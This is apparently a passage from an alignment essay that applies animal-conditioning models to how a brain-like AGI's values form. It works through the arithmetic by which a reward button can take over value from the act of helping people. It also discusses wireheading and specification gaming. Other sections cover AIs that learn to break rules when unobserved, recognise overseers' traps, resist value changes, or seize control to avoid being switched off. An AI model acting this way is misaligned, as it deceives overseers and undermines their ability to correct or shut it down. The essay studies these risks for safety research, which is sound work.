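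### When one concept predicts better than another

So far the three concepts have always appeared together. Suppose instead that the supervisor misses half the times the AGI helps someone and the person smiles, so he doesn't press the button and no reward arrives. If all three concepts are new, the Rescorla-Wagner values settle at 1 for the button and 0 for the other two, however active each concept is. This is the relative validity effect, with the button as the better predictor.

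Designers could use the effect to remove an unwanted value. If they also reward the AGI for helping people who do not smile, the learned value of the smile ends at 0. The values of the help and the button then end at 0.5 each if the two are equally active. Removing the button's value this way is much harder, because the reward never arrives without the button. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives a similar example. A reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects, so penalising an AI for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is the same as penalising it for getting caught, which sounds like a bad one.

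*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* applies this problem to an imaginary chatbot whose critic learns from human feedback. The critic can read the chatbot's thoughts, which probably include whether a statement matches what the chatbot believes. If the critic valued that match, it would value honesty, and the match would often predict approval. But the chatbot probably also tracks what the user believes. Saying what the user believes to be true is about as simple to learn and predicts approval better, since people sometimes reward false statements they believe or penalise true ones they doubt. The critic might therefore never learn to value honesty.

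### What the other theories change

Rival models of how credit is divided assign more of it to concepts that arrive late than the Rescorla-Wagner model does. The table compares the models for three equally active concepts. The figures for Mackintosh's theory use the same formula and settings as the earlier blocking example, and those for the Pearce-Hall model assume an intensity of 0.1 for each concept.

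| Theory | Value of each concept if all three are new | Value of "smiled" and of "button pressed" if "helped" is fully learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mackintosh | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pearce-Hall | About 0.34 | 0.10, after the first reward |
| Pearce's configural model | 0.33 | 0.22 |

In Mackintosh's theory each concept has its own error, so the values need not add up to 1. With the unequal rates from the last example, the value of the help ends at 0.12, the smile at 0.41 and the button at 1. The AGI would expect the whole reward from the button alone, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner model it would expect half. Since the animal experiments show signs of both separate and shared errors, the real values may fall between the two models' predictions.

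The Pearce-Hall model divides value in much the same way as the Rescorla-Wagner model, but in it the supervisor's consistency also affects later learning. If approval always follows help, the AGI stops learning about both, and it would at first be slow to adjust if the designers changed the size of the reward. An inconsistent supervisor would keep surprising the AGI, so its values would remain easier to change.

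In the configural model, the AGI learns about the whole situation, and a third of what it learns carries over to each concept alone. If it already values helping at 1, only a third of that value carries over when the smile and the button are added. The whole situation therefore gains another 0.67, and a third of this gain carries over to the smile and the button, giving each a value of 0.22. A situation with the smile and the button but no help shares two of the three parts, so it is worth 0.44, compared with nothing in the Rescorla-Wagner model. If concepts in an AGI behave this way, first teaching it to value helping would give much less protection against it valuing the smile or the button. Blocking in animals is also too variable for designers to rely on the zeros in either table.

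### An AGI's concepts are its own

In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter decides what the cues are and when each first appears, but an AGI learns its concepts for itself. It cannot value something it has no concept of. Byrnes points out that a person might find an unfamiliar pattern rewarding when they meet it, but cannot like it or plan to produce it beforehand. The AGI's values would therefore depend on the order in which it forms its concepts. It may well learn to recognise smiles before it can recognise that someone has been helped, because a smile is a simple visual pattern and recognising help requires understanding what the person needed. Finders Keepers would then favour smiles over the helping that the designers wanted it to value.

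The shares also depend on how finely the world-model divides things. Suppose it has four concepts for the smile, such as the shape of the mouth and the sound of laughter, but only one each for the help and the button. If all six are equally active, the four smile concepts together take two thirds of the value, even though the reward hasn't changed. Concepts can also overlap, as "the person was helped" does with "the person is pleased", so what the AGI learns about one carries over to the other. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* raises the worse possibility that the AGI's concepts don't match human ones and its critic learns a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward. We could still calculate each pattern's share, but we might not be able to name the patterns.

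Designers could partly control which concepts receive credit. A Thought Assessor can use only the signals that reach it, and Byrnes suggests this is one reason rats connect tastes with illness but not with shock. If the AGI's value function received no input from the part of the world-model that represents buttons, the help and the smile would share the value, with 0.33 going to the help and 0.67 to the smile under the unequal rates. But a concept such as "the supervisor's arm moved" might take the button's place. To prevent that, designers would have to find and disconnect every concept that could stand in for the button.

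### Shard theory

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, another account of how reward produces values. They think of values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and a shard for friendship begins to form.

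Here, credit goes to the thoughts that led to the reward as well as to whatever is active when it arrives. In the button example, this should favour the AGI's decision to help, which came well before the press. It would equally favour a decision to make the person smile, if that was what the AGI had been thinking.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the process might be crude. The brain could simply strengthen every computation that was running in the last 30 seconds but not just before. This would also strengthen many accidental thoughts, but they would have little lasting influence because they would not reliably lead to later rewards. Anything that did bring additional reward would keep its influence. The overview concludes that it should be fairly easy to get an agent to value what its designers want, alongside many other things, and contrasts this with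 the view that training picks out one goal at random.

The conditioning experiments support the idea that several things get credit at once. But a rule that strengthens everything active would not produce blocking, because it puts no limit on the total. Pope and Turner leave open which form of reinforcement learning the brain uses, and a shared prediction error would be compatible with most of what they say. It would make their conclusion less reassuring, though, because a desired value that arrived late might gain very little strength.

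Shard theory also offers an explanation for why people will ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but seldom give the price of the shoes to save one far away. Most of the rewards that taught them to care about children came when they were face to face with a child, so seeing a child activates that value more strongly than knowing about a distant one. Similarly, in the three-concept example, if the AGI helps someone it will never see, the smile and the button are missing, and with the values in the first row the act is worth 0.33 instead of 1.

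Critics from cognitive science object that the theory leaves out *top-down* influences, in which conscious goals direct attention and override learned urges. A thirsty man may want the juice in the office fridge but leave it because it belongs to a colleague. The critics add that people probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others say or do, not from their own rewards. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account does not yet cover imitation, culture or moral reflection. The objection also applies to the calculations above, which describe only how rewards would change an AGI's value function. An AGI that could adopt a goal because someone had explained it might acquire values in other ways.

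### Could the AGI think its way to a different answer?

A capable AGI would understand that its help led to the approval, the approval to the button press, and the press to the reward. Beliefs about causes can affect blocking in people and perhaps in rats, so this understanding might change how the AGI divides credit for the reward. In Byrnes's model the effect would be indirect, because knowing that something is rewarding differs from finding the thought of it appealing. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would produce intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, because his Thought Assessors learn from experience and hardly at all from reading about dopamine. An AGI could likewise know what the button does without coming to value it.

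Reasoning can still change which concepts are active when the reward arrives. One shard theorist describes doing this deliberately. When a friend's compliment feels good, the pleasure might by default strengthen his wish for the friend's approval, so he turns his mind to the careful thinking that earned the compliment, hoping that this habit will get the credit instead. He admits that he is acting on a hunch. Byrnes also thinks that people cannot directly control credit assignment but can influence it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

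In the button example, suppose the AGI concentrates on the help as each reward arrives, which raises that concept's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves the others at 0.2 and 0.3. The final value of helping rises from 0.17 to 0.44. *Shard Theory* leaves open how people get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, even though their inborn reward circuits don't improve. Older people may simply be thinking about more relevant things when the reward or penalty comes. But a thinker can direct its attention to serve whatever it already wants, so an AGI that had come to value the button could keep its attention on the button as each reward arrives.

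## Would the first valued concept keep its place once a better predictor of reward appears?

Blocking protects a valued concept only from later concepts that predict reward no better, and Byrnes's "Finders Keepers" rule has the same limit. In the example of the help, the smile and the button, the AGI learned to value helping first, and helping kept its value because all three later occurred together every time. A real supervisor will sometimes press the button when the AGI has helped nobody, and the button will then predict reward better than helping does.

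### From the help to the button

Suppose an AGI already values "the person was helped" (H) at 1, the full reward, while "the button was pressed" (B) is a new concept with a value of 0. From now on, a reward of 1 follows every press. The AGI has helped someone in 90% of these cases. In the rest, the button is pressed anyway, perhaps because a convincing report fooled the supervisor. Both concepts have a learning rate of 0.2.

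In the Rescorla-Wagner model, nothing changes as long as H and B occur together, because H already predicts the whole reward. The first press without help changes that:

1. Nothing predicts the reward, so the error is 1 and B rises from 0 to 0.2.
2. The next time the AGI helps someone, H and B together predict 1.2. The reward is only 1, so both lose value.
3. Over the next few ordinary occasions they lose about 0.1 each, which leaves H at 0.9 and B at 0.1.

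The loss in the last two steps is overexpectation, the effect in which rats became less afraid of a cue even though shock still followed it.

Later exceptions work the same way. B's value is below the full reward by about the current value of H, so B gains 0.2 × H and then loses half of that, while H loses 10% of its value. With one exception in every ten rewards, H loses about 1% per reward. Its *time constant*, the number of rewards it takes to fall to 37% of its starting value, is therefore about 100.

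The equations for the average change per reward give a more exact figure:

change in H = 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − H − B)

change in B = 0.2 × [0.9 × (1 − H − B) + 0.1 × (1 − B)]

Their solution has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part brings the sum of H and B back toward 1 and shrinks by 37% with each reward. The slow part moves value from H to B and shrinks by 0.97% per reward, so its time constant is 102 rewards. If only 1% of presses are exceptions, the slow part shrinks by 0.1% per reward, and its time constant is about 1,000 rewards.

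| Rewards received | H, with 10% exceptions | B, with 10% exceptions | H, with 1% exceptions | B, with 1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With 10% exceptions, B overtakes H after about 70 rewards. From then on, the AGI would rather get a button press without helping anyone than help someone without getting a press. Rarer exceptions only delay this. In both cases, about ten exceptions reduce H to a little over a third of its original value, and H eventually reaches zero. A supervisor who fails to press the button after the AGI has helped someone lowers H just as much, because H loses 20% of its value when no reward comes and later recovers only half of that loss.

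The other theories agree that B gains value, but not that H loses it. In Mackintosh's theory, a learner should give up its first value more slowly, if at all, because each concept has its own prediction error, and H's stays at zero as long as the AGI is rewarded whenever it helps. Attention to B also falls on ordinary occasions, when H is the better predictor, and recovers only partly after each exception. With the settings used earlier for blocking, B's value still reaches about 0.7 after ten exceptions, but H's stays at 1. If some help goes unrewarded, H's value falls only to roughly the share of help that is rewarded.

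A Pearce-Hall learner might come to value the button faster. In that model, a surprise on one trial lets an animal learn on the next, even from an outcome it fully expects. After a press without help, B would gain 0.2 on the next ordinary occasion (with an intensity of 0.2) and then keep most of that gain instead of losing half of it. H would lose value more slowly than in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

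The overexpectation experiments support a summed prediction error, so a brain-like AGI would probably lose at least some of the value it placed on helping. That value might survive in a hidden form, as Blaisdell and colleagues suspected their rats' fear did, but designers could hardly count on it returning.

### The best possible predictor

The button is not a perfect predictor either. If a loose wire sometimes stops a press from delivering reward, the concept of reward predicts better, and value should pass from B to that concept by the same arithmetic. No other concept can displace it. An agent that acts to obtain the reward signal directly, instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage, is *wireheading*. The name comes from experiments in which a lever sent current through a wire in a rat's brain. In 1958 James Olds reported that rats would press such a lever for 24 hours without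 stopping to eat, until they collapsed.

Byrnes says that for an agent to want reward, it must have a concept of reward in its world-model, and credit assignment must have marked that concept as good. Most people meet both conditions, if we count "feeling good" as the concept. But they have only what he calls a weak wireheading drive, because they also want other things. An agent with a strong drive would want only to feel good. A weak drive can be harmless if the other desires are strong enough to outweigh it.

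Timing may explain why, in people, credit does not all go to the concept of reward. The good feeling comes after the reward signal, and animals learn little about a cue that follows the outcome, as Krestovnikov found with vanillin. Credit goes more easily to something noticeable that comes just before the signal. Byrnes imagines a hidden experimenter who stimulates a man's reward system by radio whenever the man looks at wispy clouds. The man would come to like looking at them, and he would not immediately stop if he found out about the radio.

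Byrnes expects an AGI that can see someone reach for a reward button to want control of the button. Designers could instead pause the AGI after it sends an email, grade the email, and deliver the reward as the AGI resumes, so that nothing visible comes between the act and the reward. This would help, but a capable AGI could still form a concept of how people will grade its work. That concept would be active before the reward and would predict it very well.

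The concept of reward, too, can displace an earlier valued concept only after the agent has met cases where the two make different predictions. Byrnes later withdrew his initial assumption that an agent that had explored its whole environment would end up wanting only reward. If recharging batteries under certain conditions is always the best way to get reward, the agent can go on valuing the recharging for its own sake. This is ordinary blocking, because the concept of reward predicts no better than the recharging does. It predicts better once the agent has received reward in some other way, for instance by tampering with the signal once.

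Byrnes thinks it would be hard to prevent even a weak drive. He suggests finding the concept of reward inside the world-model and disconnecting it from the value function. One reader proposed keeping the reward signal out of the world-model, but admitted that this would fail as soon as the AGI inspected its own running code.

Byrnes argues that an AGI absorbed in its own reward could be dangerous, though it might sound useless but harmless, like a person on a drug. It would have to plan beforehand, and because it would expect people to switch it off and repair the fault, it would have reason to take control of its surroundings first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are beginning to appear in existing AI systems. It warns that a narrow focus on reward could miss related motivations that are at least as plausible.

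### How much should reward shape the AGI's desires?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning that improves the AGI's picture of the world from learning that changes what it wants. He calls the second kind sculpting, and it makes the value function match the reward function more and more closely. With too much sculpting, the AGI's desires also fit the mistakes in the reward function. For example, if the reward includes human feedback, the AGI might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, and wireheading is a special case.

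This is why Byrnes does not want learning to converge fully. He does want some convergence, because an AGI's values start out random and reward has to give them a direction. Designers might let the AGI keep learning about the world but stop updating its desires at some point. Stopping those updates after the first 10 rewards in the table would have kept H at 0.93.

Byrnes thinks a single cut-off is too crude, because the AGI may learn a different desire before the one its designers want. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people visibly react when they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong value. Ordinary methods against overfitting, such as penalising complicated solutions, would help only if the intended desire were the simpler one.

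Byrnes sees more promise in preventing some updates while allowing others, and thinks human compassion may work this way. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people, and to react to their suffering, when they are physically present. The learned detector still responds to thoughts about absent people, but it stops updating while they are away. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AGI whose reward depended only on visible events would receive no penalty for that thought.

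Designers would have to choose carefully which updates to prevent. In the example of H and B, they would have to stop B from gaining value when no person is present. Freezing the value of H on those occasions would achieve nothing, because H is inactive then. H loses its value later, on ordinary occasions, after B has gained value.

Designers could also change the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. Suppose that only the sight of a spider triggers an inborn penalty. The thought of an unseen spider nearby feels bad at first because it resembles the sight, but the value function soon learns the difference, and closing one's eyes becomes a relief. The fear lasts only if the thought's resemblance to the sight also triggers the penalty. Similarly, if a reward function could respond to the AGI's belief that it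 had helped someone, the AGI would also be rewarded for help that nobody noticed, and the button would lose some of its advantage as a predictor of reward.

With too little sculpting, the AGI's final desires would depend on what it happened to learn early, which could vary with small details of training. Byrnes regards this as minor compared with a second problem, which is that a concept like "helping" is a loose bundle of associations that can conflict in new situations. For example, an AGI might wonder whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith would help him. A person can consider such a case from several sides and notice how each feels, but Byrnes doubts that an AGI without human-like social instincts could settle it in the same way.

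One reader replied that language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human culture. Byrnes agrees that current language models are mostly fine, and he attributes this to their imitation of human writing. He expects the influence of imitation to shrink as the role of reinforcement learning grows, and to disappear in a brain-like AGI. He offers no solution to the dilemma of too much or too little sculpting.

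### An agent that chooses its own experiences

Unlike Kamin's rats, a planning agent can sometimes refuse a trial, and it would judge that choice by its current values. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines a man who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up. The man would not make himself believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon, because that would do nothing to save the moon. A reader objected that people fool themselves in such ways all the time. Even so, an AGI with H at 1 and B at 0 would judge a plan to press the button by those values and find little appeal in it.

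Such an agent may also avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. An AGI that valued helping could leave the button alone and tell the supervisor when it had not earned a reward. If this reduced the exceptions from 10% to 1%, the AGI would keep valuing helping for ten times as long.

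Some people go further and change their own rewards. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. An AGI with access to its own code could do much more, such as setting its learning rate to zero or undoing each change to its values.

Byrnes expects most AGIs to resist changes to their desires. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would turn down a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. *Broad Picture of Human Values* similarly describes values as opposing plans that would weaken them. Byrnes does not think resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in themselves as they get older. One reader doubted that this openness to change would carry over to a much more capable AGI, because people do not pursue their goals hard enough to think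 of protecting them.

Resistance to value change is useful to designers only if the AGI already has the values they want. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) relies on such resistance in describing how one might train an AI to make diamonds. The AI first comes to value diamonds, then training preserves that value until the AI is clever enough to protect it without help. But an AGI that had come to value the button could protect that value in the same way.

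The main difficulty is that the exceptions may come before the AGI can foresee their effects. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and that no supervisor will notice every violation. "Follow the rules" therefore predicts reward most of the time, while "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" always does. These two concepts relate to each other as H and B do, and about ten unnoticed violations would move most of the value from the first to the second. There may also be no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, because flattery shades gradually into manipulation.

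Designers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to cheat, and penalise the AI when it takes them. Byrnes thinks this would mainly teach it to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner punished several times for trying to escape will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead. Byrnes also rejects the hope that the AI will prefer the simpler rule that cheating is always bad, because existing programs can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when it turns blue.

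His argument is convincing about the direction of learning but less so about its endpoint. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the better predictor eventually gains all the associative strength, but only if the exceptions continue and the AGI does nothing to prevent them. If the AGI begins to protect its values while H is still at 0.9, they might stay close to what they were at that point.

### Surviving an unwanted reward

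An agent cannot avoid every experience that might change it. Turner defines *value drift* as a substantial change, caused by reward, in the relative strength of the values that guide an agent in everyday life. An agent's own desires can lead to this drift. In his example, Alice, an atheist, starts dating Rick, who is religious. Her wish to please him makes church attractive, but a plan to convert would conflict with her other values, so she tells herself instead that church is interesting and that she can always leave. Because she enjoys the visits, she comes to value religion for its own sake, and eventually she converts.

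Readers questioned how one of Alice's values could hide its plan from the others if they all rely on the same world-model. One reader suggested that she takes a series of small steps, each acceptable to all her values, so nothing is hidden. On either account, deliberate incomplete exploration fails because Alice doesn't recognize any single step as the one to refuse.

Turner also asks what a prisoner could do if a villain were about to stimulate his reward system to turn him into an addict. He answers that the prisoner should imagine, as convincingly as possible, that he is saving a puppy's life. Credit assignment works only with what is in the mind, so the reward would strengthen his altruism. In the example of H and B, an AGI that vividly imagined helping someone during an undeserved press would learn from that press as if it were deserved. H would be at 1 and fully active, so the reward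 would cause no error and B would gain nothing. If the imagined help were only half as vivid as real help, half the error would remain.

Turner says people can't do the trick in practice. Another reader pointed out that an agent must detach its thinking from reality whenever the reward arrives, which might work for rare and predictable events but would make the agent useless if it had to do it all day.

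A less demanding defence may come from the agent's knowledge of the world. In an online exchange, one contributor imagined a man who loves studying mathematics and tries ketamine before an evening's work. He has a good time, so the idea of taking ketamine gains some value. But he also learns that he cannot do mathematics on ketamine, and his much stronger love of mathematics now counts against taking it again. Someone replied that an agent can learn about consequences faster than credit assignment works.

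This defence depends on the size of the reward. If studying has a value of 1 and one dose adds 0.2 to the value of ketamine, studying easily outweighs ketamine. A drug whose first dose added 2 would outweigh studying at once. Repeated smaller rewards could have the same effect, because a value strong enough to prevent a choice today may not be strong enough after another hundred rewards.

Even a good value that survives may have little influence. *Value drift threat models* considers an AGI with a thousand desires, one of which happens to match human interests exactly, and argues that this one desire is not enough for safety because training shaped all the desires together to score well on some measure. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the related worry that desires about future outcomes may in the long run overpower desires to be honest or helpful.

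Turner agreed that a more hopeful story about an AI trained to win human approval was plausible. In the story, early rewards make the AI value honesty. Later it realises that tricking people would also win approval, but it stays well away from trickery because it does not want to start liking it. The story's writer doubted the story, because training in a complicated environment should also reward a habit of trying new things, and that habit would lead toward manipulation. Turner replied that the habit would become more selective, since noticing that one's values have changed for the worse is unpleasant. He said he was not very confident that this would apply to AI.

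The contributor with the ketamine example proposed an experiment to test this kind of defence. An agent would first learn to jump high for reward, then find green potions that reduce how high it can jump but multiply the reward enough to leave it better off. He expected the agent to try the potions and then avoid them, because it would already dislike anything that weakened its jumping. He also saw that the result might depend on whether the potions became appealing before the agent discovered what they do to its jumping. When someone later asked about the results, he had not yet run the experiment.
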